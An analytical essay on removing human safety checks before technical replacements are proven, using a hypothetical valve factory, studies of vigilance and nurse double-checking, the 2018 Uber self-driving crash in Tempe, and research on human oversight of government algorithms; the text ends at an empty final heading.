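# Removing Human Safety Checks Before Their Technical Replacements Work

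## What counts as removing a human check on a promise

Many dangerous activities depend on people whose job includes catching mistakes. Track inspectors look for defects in railway lines, quality inspectors sign off each step in the assembly of an aircraft, and operators in a chemical plant watch the pressure in a reactor and close a valve if it climbs. Organisations have long replaced such people with devices and programs, often sensibly, since a machine can measure things the eye misses. But if the person leaves before the machine works, neither is looking for errors in the meantime. How often have organisations dropped human checks for technology that did not yet work, and what happened when they did? AI developers and their customers now face the same choice, as programs take over approval and review that people used to do.

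Any count depends on what goes into it, and most of the candidate cases are arguable. So the terms need some care.

### Checks, safeguards and the stages of a promise

A human check is a person whose duties include noticing or stopping a dangerous error. Miché and Périnet (2009) describe a method they developed at the French industrial-risk institute INERIS in *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers*. They count only activity that opposes the chain of events leading to an accident, not work that merely keeps the process running. A worker who tests the seal of a pipe before anyone uses it is therefore a check, but one who loads a reagent into a reactor is not.

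Miché and Périnet also split each check into three tasks: detecting the problem, diagnosing it well enough to choose a response, and acting. The split is useful because technology often takes over only one of them. If a camera detects a crack and lights a lamp, someone still has to diagnose the problem and stop the line. A firm that dismisses its inspector because it has the camera has removed diagnosis and action without replacing them.

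A technical safeguard is a device or program that prevents, detects or stops a dangerous error. It begins as a proposal. A law or a regulator may then require it, which doesn't make the device any more capable, though it can feel like a guarantee. Later someone installs it and switches it on. It becomes a working safeguard only when it is in service and someone has measured its performance in real conditions. Before it enters service it is a promised safeguard, even if a contract or statute requires it.

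Engineers have a finer scale for some of this, described in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a guide from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The scale runs from preliminary research at level 1, through laboratory demonstrations at around level 4, to level 9, where a technology has operated successfully, as part of a product, in its intended environment. But the scale rates a technology in general, while a human check is removed at a particular place. A camera that has reached level 9 in other factories is still a promise in a factory where it has not yet been installed. French rules for hazardous plants are closer to what is needed. Under a 2005 decree, an operator may count a safety measure when estimating the probability of an accident only if the measure is effective, fast enough for the events it has to control, tested and maintained.

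### Four conditions

Early removal means ending or weakening a human check while the replacement that serves as the reason is still only a promise. A case has to meet four conditions:

1. A human check existed.
2. An organisation ended it or weakened it.
3. On that date the replacement was not yet working, and had not even entered service.
4. The decision-maker gave the replacement as a reason.

A weakened check is easy to miss because the post responsible for it can remain. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives an example in *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, its 2003 guidance for industries such as oil, chemicals, rail and nuclear power. In 1992, fires at the Hickson & Welch plant in Castleford killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had arranged the job, and the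 area manager they reported to was still in place but overworked. The account doesn't involve technology, so this was not early removal, but a check weakens in the same way when a firm reduces its number of inspectors in anticipation of a machine.

The opposite mistake is to count an announcement as a removal. Gates (2019), in *Boeing revamps quality control*, reported that Boeing planned to cut about 450 of its just over 3,000 quality-inspector posts in the Seattle area that year, and perhaps as many again in 2020. Boeing argued that smart tools and redesigned work had made thousands of checks unnecessary. Gates (2024), in *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work*, reported that the cuts had not gone ahead. Boeing said it had kept the posts and reinstated any checks it had removed. Some checks may therefore have been missing for a time, but a count based on the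 2019 plan would include about 900 post cuts that never happened.

Boeing also shows why the definition has to include the reason for removing a check. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024), a staff summary of regulators' letters, press reports and whistleblowers' accounts, describes a years-long effort to eliminate quality inspections and rely on workers to inspect their own work. Where self-inspection was the only substitute, the removal may have been dangerous, but no one was relying on a promised technical replacement. Boeing was citing new tools for other inspections in the same years, so each check has to be classified separately.

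Regulators have warned against early removal for decades. In guidance that is not compulsory, HSE told firms, "Don't reduce staff or reorganise before required actions are completed." It also told them to set clear criteria in advance for when a new arrangement is safe to start, and to be ready to reverse the change.

### The other possible orders

An organisation can remove a check and introduce its replacement in four other orders. In removal at installation, it drops the check when it switches the device on, without having measured how well the device performs. This is better than having no check at all, because the device is checking for errors, but nobody knows how many it misses.

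Removal after proof means measuring how well the replacement works before removing the human check. European rules for drug manufacturing require this when a firm replaces manual inspection with an automated method. According to the PDA Letter, a magazine for drug manufacturers, the firm should validate the equipment on known defects and show that it is "equal to, or better than, manual inspection methods". Operators should then test it with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch. This is an equal-safety test, a rule that allows a change only after someone has shown it to be at least as safe as the present arrangement.

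Boeing followed the same order with a thin electronic ribbon that measures the gaps at 120 bolts where the wing of a 787 meets the body. Gates reported in 2019 that inspectors kept checking every aircraft after the ribbon arrived, and moved to occasional checks when Boeing's data showed few defects. That data is good evidence only if defects were recorded. The machinists' union accused managers of pressing inspectors to have defects fixed without recording them, and federal investigators substantiated a complaint about unrecorded repairs to wiring elsewhere in the plant. If defect counts fall because people stop recording defects, a check removed on the basis of those counts should be classed as removed at installation, since the tool has not been proven.

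In the two remaining orders, the human check stays in place. In one, the technology is late and the organisation keeps the person past the planned date. In the other, the organisation keeps both the person and the technology, with no plan to drop either.

Track inspection on US railways has passed through several of these orders, and the latest stage is hard to classify. From 2018 the large freight railways tested automated systems that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their alignment. Several kept visual inspections at or above the legal minimum during the tests. On 5 December 2025 the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), granted a five-year waiver that lets railways inspect by eye once a week instead of twice if they run the automated system at least monthly. The industry had asked to reduce visual inspections to twice a month.

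This is not early removal, because the equipment is in service and has a record. One freight railway, BNSF, has worked under a similar waiver since 2021, and a commuter line on Long Island has been allowed since the 1970s to do weekly visual inspections, with quarterly runs of a staffed measuring car. But the proof is incomplete. An advisory group met 11 times over the test results and closed without a consensus. The agency had concluded only that the tests demonstrated "potential safety benefits", and wrote that it "needs data" to confirm the industry's claims of earlier detection, fewer injuries and greater efficiency. Its parent department, the U.S. Department of Transportation, presented the waiver in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) as expanded field testing with "only minor changes" to other inspections, although the waiver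 halves the minimum number of visual inspections.

The Federal Railroad Administration answered the charge that it had acted before the proof was in by pointing out that data from a railway that still inspects twice a week cannot show that inspecting once a week is safe. Some tests of equal safety cannot be finished without trying the reduction, and in those cases the best available protection is a reversible trial. Under this waiver, a railway must return to the old frequency if the automated system finds more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 of the more serious kind. That makes the waiver closer to removing a check after its replacement is proven than to removing it when the replacement is installed. However, the trigger responds only to what the system measures, and track inspectors told the agency that their experience counts most at switches and other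 special track work. Protection against errors the trigger misses is slower. Railways must report every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours, and the agency can pause the waiver.

Two situations resemble early removal but belong neither in this category nor in the other four. The first is deferral, which means postponing a required safeguard while the dangerous activity continues. This happened for years with positive train control, a US system that automatically stops or slows a train to prevent certain collisions and derailments. Deferral takes nobody off the job, so the activity is as safe as it was the year before, though less safe than the law intended. It can turn into something worse if an organisation has already cut staff because it expected the safeguard by the original deadline. In the second situation, people start a new activity without a human check and promise that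 the safeguard will follow. This may be just as dangerous, but it doesn't involve removing an existing check.

### One factory, one fact at a time

A hypothetical factory makes valves for gas heaters. An inspector examines every valve for cracks and can stop the line. On 20 February the manager writes to the staff that a camera will take over this work, and on 1 March the inspector's post ends. The camera arrives in June and starts running on 1 July. By 1 October, trials with deliberately cracked valves have shown that it finds at least as many cracks as the inspector did.

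All four conditions hold, so this is early removal. The uncovered interval, the time between the loss of a human check and the arrival of a working replacement, is the seven months from 1 March to 1 October. From July the camera is probably catching some of the cracks, but until the trials are complete nobody can say what share. Changing one fact changes the verdict:

| What changes | How the case now counts |
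|---|---|
| The inspector stays, but from 1 March examines one valve in ten | Early removal, by weakening |
| The post ends on 1 July, when the camera starts running | Removal at installation |
| The post ends on 2 October, after the trials | Removal after proof |
| The manager sees that the camera is late and keeps the inspector until October | Check kept because the technology was late |
| The camera passes its trials and the inspector stays as well | Both kept |
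| A regulator required the camera by 1 March and extends the deadline to October; the inspector stays throughout | Deferral |
| The factory never had anyone looking for cracks | No human check to remove |
| The manager's letter gives falling sales as the only reason, and nobody mentions a camera until May | Removal for another reason |

Some changes fall into more than one category. Suppose the camera had passed its trials before 1 March, but the inspector also used to feel each valve for loose fittings, which no camera can detect. Removing the inspector is then removal after proof for cracks, but it leaves loose fittings unchecked. If the manager has promised that a second sensor will deal with them next year, ending that part of the inspection is early removal.

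Or say the trials took place in February, the camera did worse than the inspector, and the manager went ahead because it was cheaper. That fails any equal-safety test, but the manager knowingly traded safety for savings and did not rely on a promise. It becomes early removal again if the manager justifies the decision by pointing to a software update that the supplier expects in the autumn, because the replacement is then the updated camera, which does not exist yet.

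A manager who mentions both the camera and the wage bill still meets the fourth condition, because the promised safeguard only has to be one of the reasons.

### Why the date of the reason matters

The factory is easy to classify because the manager's letter is dated. Without the letter, we could not tell whether the manager counted on a camera and lost seven months of inspection, or cut a post to save money and found the camera afterwards. The manager's later account cannot settle this, because before an accident it is tempting to say that the camera was always the plan, and after one it may be tempting to say that the camera had nothing to do with the decision.

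American courts face the same problem when they review government decisions. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the department's 2017 decision to end DACA, a programme that shielded some immigrants from deportation. The department had said the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, a new secretary added policy reasons. The Court refused to consider them and held that an agency must defend its actions on "the reasons it gave when it acted". Reasons given late may be adopted only to win a lawsuit, and critics have to keep answering new ones. The rule applies to federal agencies, not private firms, but late reasons from a factory manager are suspect too.

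Records of this kind from the time are often missing. HSE advises firms to write down their decisions and the reasons for them, but firms need not publish what they write. In 2019 Boeing publicly justified fewer inspections by citing better tools, better-designed work and the claim that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects. Another motive was that mechanics who verify their own work do not have to wait for an inspector, but Gates learned of it only because the Seattle Times obtained internal talking points for managers. Regulators' decisions are easier to trace, as the signed and dated letter on track inspection shows. Any count will therefore over-represent public bodies, regulated industries and cases that ended in an official inquiry.

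When the check, its removal and the missing replacement are documented but the reason for the removal is not, the case can only be called a possible early removal. In other cases the reason is documented but may be a pretext, since "a machine will do it better" sounds nicer than "we want to spend less". These cases still count, because we can usually look up what decision-makers said at the time but not what they privately believed, and their statements told workers, regulators and the public that a machine would cover the gap.

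## The argument for removing a check early

A factory manager who lets an inspector go before the replacement camera arrives may have thought it through. The manager might argue that the inspector misses a lot, so the factory loses little protection by letting the inspector go. The camera will do the job better and is due within the year, and if it is late, the factory can hire an inspector again. Meanwhile, the saved wages help pay for the camera, which brings it sooner. On this view, keeping the inspector also harms people, because paying for a poor check delays a better one.

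The argument has five premises:

1. The human check catches little.
2. The technology will do the same job.
3. It will arrive on time.
4. The organisation can restore the check if the technology does not arrive.
5. The early savings pay for the technology or speed it up.

If the inspector catches many errors, all of those get through between the inspector's removal and the camera's arrival. (An inspector who catches nothing should go whether or not a camera is coming, so the promise of one is irrelevant.) If the camera catches only some of those errors, the ones it misses keep getting through after it is installed, because nobody goes back to looking for them. If the camera is late, more errors accumulate with each month of delay.

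Restoring the check would cap that loss, but it means finding and training people after their budget has gone elsewhere. The US Navy had this problem when it tried to rebuild ship crews it had cut. Someone also has to admit that the camera is late enough to justify the expense, which is hard while the supplier keeps promising it for next quarter. If the camera never works, the gap will remain unless someone can restore the check.

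Of the five premises, only the one about savings could make early removal safer than keeping the inspector until the camera works. The other four can only reduce the harm of early removal.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the factory makes ten dangerously cracked valves a year. The inspector stops 60% of them, so four reach customers. The camera will stop 90% and let through one, but it stops none until it works. Removing the inspector before then therefore lets six more cracked valves reach customers each year, or 30 in total if the camera takes five years.

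The factory eventually lets through fewer cracked valves than if it had kept the inspector for good. The working camera misses three fewer a year than the inspector did, so it takes two years to offset the 6 extra cracked valves and ten years to offset the 30. A defender of early removal can truthfully say that the change reduces the total in the long run, but the manager could also have kept the inspector until the camera worked and then switched.

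| What the factory does | Cracked valves reaching customers in 15 years, if the camera takes 1 year | The same, if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the inspector and never uses the camera | 60 | 60 |
| Dismisses the inspector now and uses the camera when it works | 24 | 60 |
| Keeps the inspector until the camera works, then switches | 18 | 30 |
| Keeps the inspector until the camera works, then keeps both | 9.6 | 24 |

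If the camera arrives on the same day either way, keeping the inspector until then brings the same later benefit without the earlier loss. The safety case for early removal therefore depends on getting the camera much sooner. Each year with neither inspector nor camera lets through six more cracked valves than a year with the inspector, while each year the camera arrives sooner prevents three. So the factory has to gain two years for every year it goes without a check. If the camera would take six years with the inspector in place, dismissing the inspector has to cut that to two years just to break even.

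If a person stops a share *p* of errors and the technology will stop a larger share *q*, removing the person early breaks even when it cuts the wait for the technology to a fraction 1 − *p*/*q* of what it would have been. For example, suppose the technology will stop 90% of cracks and would take six years to arrive with an inspector still in place. If the inspector stops only 10% of cracks, the wait has to shrink to five years and four months, which is easy to achieve. If the inspector stops 80%, it has to shrink to eight months, which is close to hopeless.

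These sums treat all errors as equally bad and assume that the camera checks for everything the inspector did. If the camera can detect only half of the dangerous faults, it stops 4.5 a year, fewer than the inspector's six, and the factory is worse off than it was with the inspector.

### Keeping both

The last row of the table is calculated as if the inspector and the camera fail independently. The camera misses one cracked valve a year and the inspector catches 60% of what the camera misses, so 0.4 a year get through. But such failures are often not independent. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) analysed a person and a program that both look for signs of cancer in breast X-rays. They found that the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their separate chances plus a covariance, which is positive when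 the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

Hairline cracks may be hard for both the inspector and the camera to detect. If the inspector would always miss the same valve that the camera misses each year, keeping both still lets one through a year, no better than the camera alone. If the inspector is good at finding exactly the cracks that the camera misses, the number could fall to zero.

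People also examine things differently when a machine is helping them. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 film readers the X-rays of 60 women, half of whom had cancer, with a program's marks on suspicious areas. The sample deliberately included many cancers that the program missed. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the marks. Of the cancers that the program did not mark, the unaided readers recalled 46% for further tests and the aided readers 21%. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on film, but excluding those six only changed the figures to 54% and 33%. The aided readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

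The test was harsher than ordinary practice. The aided readers knew the program from an earlier trial in which it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them that this set would be different. In that trial, the program made no significant difference to readers' average performance. The researchers also could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Still, an inspector who relies on the camera in this way might catch only 30% of the cracks it misses, and keeping both inspector and camera would then let through 0.7 cracked valves a year instead of 0.4.

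Some theorists argue that extra checkers can make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Extra guards may share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or lead their employer to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated these effects in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of the three.

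Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that whether extra guards help depends on how strong these effects are. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead makes the others 5% less effective than they were, the force soon becomes almost perfectly effective as it grows. Bunn knew of no public data showing which assumption is right, and recommended testing with mock attacks. A factory can run a similar test by putting cracked valves on the line and checking whether its inspector and its camera catch them.

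If such a test shows that the inspector adds almost nothing to a working camera, the factory has a good reason to eliminate the inspector's job. But it can only run the test once the camera is in place.

### Will the technology arrive on time?

Organisations usually plan early removal around a date, and dates for new technology have a reputation for being unreliable. The best-known research is by Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of large projects, and his colleagues. In *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013) examined 1,471 information-technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One in six projects had an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%.

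Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) later collected data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014 for *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. The median project cost what its managers had budgeted, and overruns were about as common as underruns, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the budget because a few projects went far over. Delays in the 962 projects with schedule data followed a similar though less extreme pattern. The researchers' fitted curve implies that about a quarter of projects running more than 8% late would take at least twice as long as planned, and about 3% would take at least five times as long.

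For someone deciding whether to dismiss an inspector, the rare long delay matters more than the typical short one, because harm builds up until the camera arrives. Suppose five cameras in six arrive after one year, as planned, and the sixth takes five years. The typical factory then suffers 6 extra errors, but the average is 10, and half of that comes from the late camera.

The figures also leave out the worst cases, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on cancelled projects. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) describes one. In 1996 the British benefits agency and the post office signed a £1 billion contract to replace paper-based benefit payments at 20,000 post offices by January 1999. They abandoned the project in May 1999, when the software was unfinished and forecast to be three years late. An organisation that removes a check while waiting for a project like that leaves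 a permanent gap unless it can restore the check.

Dan Gardner, who wrote a book with Flyvbjerg, says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that about 8.5% of projects meet both budget and schedule, and that 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. That measure counts a project that misses a target by a week as a failure, so it can't be used to estimate how long the gap would last between removing a check and having a working replacement. Budzier and Flyvbjerg also concluded from a review of earlier work that academic studies did not support the most alarming industry statistics.

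Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, objects more broadly that Flyvbjerg's databases do not appear to be open to other researchers, so nobody else can check the data. Chapman used public records of all 138 major English road schemes completed from 2001 to 2016. The typical overrun was 2.4% of cost, and in the later half of the period the typical scheme came in 6% under budget. Chapman prefers the median because outliers do not distort it. That is reasonable for judging whether road builders are competent, but a manager without an inspector has to worry about the outliers. The English roads do well even with the outliers included, since the underruns outweighed the overruns in total value.

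The case for removing a check early therefore depends largely on which group of projects the promised safeguard belongs to. A camera that already runs in dozens of similar factories somewhat resembles a road scheme, though Chapman measured cost, not delay. A new safeguard that has to work with many other systems is closer to the IT projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think connections between components explain the extreme overruns, because a problem in one component spreads to those that depend on it. They simulated 5,000 projects of 300 components each, in which an overrun in one component spread to others, and got a distribution with the same kind of long tail.

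Public bodies should allow for delay even when a project is on budget. In *Overspend?* (2013), a study of government IT projects, the ordinary projects had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned.

### Do the savings bring it sooner?

There is good evidence that labour costs affect what firms invent. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, followed the patents of 3,236 machinery firms from 1997 to 2011 and wages in the countries where those firms sold their machines. A 1% rise in low-skill wages led to 2% to 5% more automation inventions, while the same firms' other machinery inventions did not respond. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 made labour cheaper, foreign firms more exposed to the German market produced fewer automation inventions.

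Higher labour costs affect buyers of technology as well as its inventors. Acemoglu and Finkelstein (2006), in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*, studied American hospitals after a reform of Medicare payments raised the relative cost of labour. The hospitals cut labour sharply and seem to have adopted a range of new medical technologies.

Neither study is about safeguards, and patents are weak evidence of how soon a particular device will pass its trials. The wage result may not apply to skilled checkers, because Hémous and colleagues found that a rise in high-skill wages reduced automation inventions by a similar amount. A more serious problem is that early removal weakens the incentive to buy the replacement. Part of a camera's appeal to a factory is that it saves the inspector's wages, and a factory that has already dismissed the inspector has no such wages left to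 save. Promising to end the post on the day the camera passes its trials keeps that incentive intact. The wage evidence therefore supports removing the check after its replacement is proven more than it supports removing it early.

The savings from removing a check early might still help pay for its replacement. Firms that must buy an expensive safeguard want something in return, and US railroads have linked smaller train crews to their spending on train control. But a firm that can borrow against the later savings can keep its inspector in the meantime. Only a firm that cannot raise the money any other way needs the inspector's wages, and even then someone has to make sure the money reaches the project. According to *Overspend?*, half of public-sector IT projects had suffered budget cuts over the previous four years, averaging 75%.

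More money may not speed up the work either. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite the software engineer Fred Brooks, who pointed out in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project does harm. If the camera is late because its software keeps confusing scratches with cracks, spending the inspector's wages on it may do little to speed it up. If the factory instead spends those wages on something that prevents more than six errors a year from the start, such as better casting equipment, that may be an excellent decision, but the reason for it has nothing to do with the camera.

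A bolder manager might argue that dismissing the inspector gives everybody a reason to get the camera running, because no one is looking for cracks. That may be true where the danger is visible and the person who made the promise will answer for it. But climate policy suggests that a promise can also reduce the pressure to act. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history of climate targets since 1992 into five phases, from a general aim of stabilising greenhouse gases to the temperature limits of the 2015 Paris agreement. New technological promises became prominent over that period, including capturing carbon dioxide at power stations and, later, removing it from the air. Each made acting later look cheaper, which made costly and unpopular but already tested measures less urgent.

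Carbon capture is the closest parallel to removing a check early. Developers got permission for new fossil-fuel power stations more easily if the stations were "ready" for capture equipment, but the equipment itself hardly got beyond research facilities. McLaren and Markusson write that such promises can be sincere and still cause delay that becomes visible only in hindsight. According to The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *The CDR gap* (2026), the most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century still rely on 5.2 billion tonnes more carbon removal in 2050 than countries have pledged.

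Some researchers think this danger is overstated or short of evidence. A history of targets cannot show what governments would have done without the promises, and they might have put off expensive measures anyway. Some of the promised technologies also partly met expectations, as when switching from coal to gas helped several countries emit less per unit of energy. And in most of this history governments were slow to adopt new measures but seldom dropped existing ones, which is closer to deferral than to early removal. The history is weak evidence about how often promises cause delay, but it describes how they can, and the same could happen in a factory. A manager who expects the camera next year has less reason to train the inspector, buy better lamps or fix the casting process now.

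The usual reply in the climate debate is that the world needs both emission cuts and carbon removal. *Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026) argues that this reply does little to prevent delay unless the speaker explains what doing both means and how to achieve it. Likewise, a factory that promises to keep its inspector until the camera works should put the inspector's wages in next year's budget.

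## How many errors human checks catch

The valve inspector in the example stopped 60% of dangerous cracks, but that figure was invented. If real inspectors stop only 10%, dismissing one early lets few additional cracks through. People who want to drop a check tend to say that it catches almost nothing. Researchers have measured several kinds of check, and the results range from good to very poor.

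### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolled the Bay of Biscay for hours at a time, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to stay alert, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev describes the test he devised in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second, and 12 times in 20 minutes (about one move in a hundred) it skipped a step. Volunteers had to report the skips. Some watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

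Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review for tank crews. A half-hour break fully restored it. In another version of the experiment, volunteers did much better after a telephone call telling them to try harder. The interruption itself probably helped, because warning people to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work.

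In three early laboratory results that the 2025 review reproduces, volunteers still caught more than half the signals at the end of a session, so the common summary of these findings, "people can't monitor", is too strong. One group's detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%, and the other two fell from around 70% to slightly above 50% after 80 minutes or more. But the volunteers had about 30 signals an hour to look for, and detection gets worse as signals become rarer. A plant operator who sees one dangerous reading a year may do much worse.

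A person watching for signals may miss one because they have become less able to tell it from the background, because they have become more reluctant to report something doubtful, or because they are looking away or daydreaming. In many experiments, false reports fell along with correct ones, which points to reluctance. One analysis of 30 published studies suggests that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare they are. Psychologists still disagree about how much each cause contributes, but the causes call for different remedies. Practice with frequent cracks may help an inspector who has stopped expecting them, since people trained with frequent signals did better even when signals later became rare. This training won't help much if the inspector isn't paying attention.

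### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers have tried to measure how much the second nurse's check helps.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the second nurse caused the difference, double-checking stopped almost three in ten of the errors that would otherwise have got through, but it took well over a thousand double checks to prevent one error. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically. That must depend on the medicine, since a thousand extra checks are probably a waste of time for a mild painkiller but may be worthwhile for a drug that kills at ten times the intended dose.

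Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, of which only three were randomised, one of them in a simulation. AHRQ PSNet, a US government digest of patient-safety research, notes that only one high-quality study found fewer errors with double checks and that none found a difference in harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* later cited them for a different claim, that double checking is "not an effective intervention". The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices objected to this kind of inference in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that a shortage of good studies is no reason to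 abandon the checks, though it wants hospitals to use them selectively. Data are also scarce in the dispute over the size of US train crews.

The largest direct observation study suggests why the results are so weak. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these. Nurses checked nearly all of them together, but in 3,296 cases the first nurse shared information that could steer the second, such as the dose before the second had worked it out. Only 36 doses got an independent check. Doses with a required double check did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that one nurse handled alone. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, though those nurses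 may also be more careful in other ways.

So the study is good evidence that the usual form of double checking adds little, but it provides almost no evidence about independent checking, which hardly ever happened. Double checking showed the same weakness in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*. Observers counted 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step and did not notice the error.

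Staffing also affects how well double checks work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten the procedure, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons. If a hospital has too few nurses on a ward and finds that double checks there achieve nothing, that result mostly reflects the understaffing.

### One operator in Tempe

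People also find it hard to watch for errors in a machine that is usually right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems and found that people monitor a system too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not prevent it. The effect also tends to grow as the machine improves, because a person who almost never sees a failure stops looking for one. The mammogram readers who were reassured by the absence of a computer's mark made a related mistake.

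On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash.

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat alongside with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual that the car or traffic did. In September and October, Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that simplified note-taking, and it told investigators that one person could now do both jobs and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people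 per car. The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as a note-taker, and on 25 October 2017 Uber switched her to training as a sole operator.

The operator had little technology to back her up. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second and did not alert the operator during that time. Uber had designed this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

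Uber's design switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

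A camera also recorded the operator, but nothing in the car warned operators who looked away, and supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

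The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing causes included Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. The board also concluded that the loss of the second operator had removed a layer of protection and left the remaining operator with more to do, including using the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

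A second operator might not have saved Herzberg, since that person might have been looking at the laptop. But it is harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat, and the board described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's duties as well as a lookout. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and added a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

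The tablet was already in service when Uber merged the jobs, so the human check on note-taking was removed at installation, not early. The board criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk, so it would be a stretch to call this removal after proof. Uber justified the change by the tablet, which took over the note-taking, but the change also removed the second person watching the road, and Uber neither provided nor promised a replacement for that check.

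### Rules that require a person

Governments often assume that a person will catch a machine's errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies based on this assumption. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials be free to overrule the machine, or that their involvement be meaningful.

Green argues that the evidence does not support the assumption behind these rules, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept bad advice and override good advice. Requiring a human reviewer therefore leaves many of the algorithm's errors in place while making it look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed off. Something similar happened in Tempe, where the software left emergencies to an operator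 the company hardly supervised, and investigators named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

A defender of these rules can reply that a reviewer who catches one in five wrong decisions still helps the people those decisions affect, and gives everyone else somebody to appeal to. Poor results under current conditions also don't show how well reviewers could do with more time, regular feedback and test cases with known errors.

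If an agency never measures how many errors its reviewers catch, though, nobody can know whether this defence applies to them.

Green's own proposal partly answers the reply. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then review the case. This is an argument against adopting a faulty algorithm and relying on an untested reviewer to catch its errors. If an algorithm is already in use, removing its reviewer is not justified on these grounds, because the algorithm would keep making the same errors and whatever share the reviewer catches would get through. The same distinction applies to people who approve the commands of AI agents.

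### What a low catch rate proves

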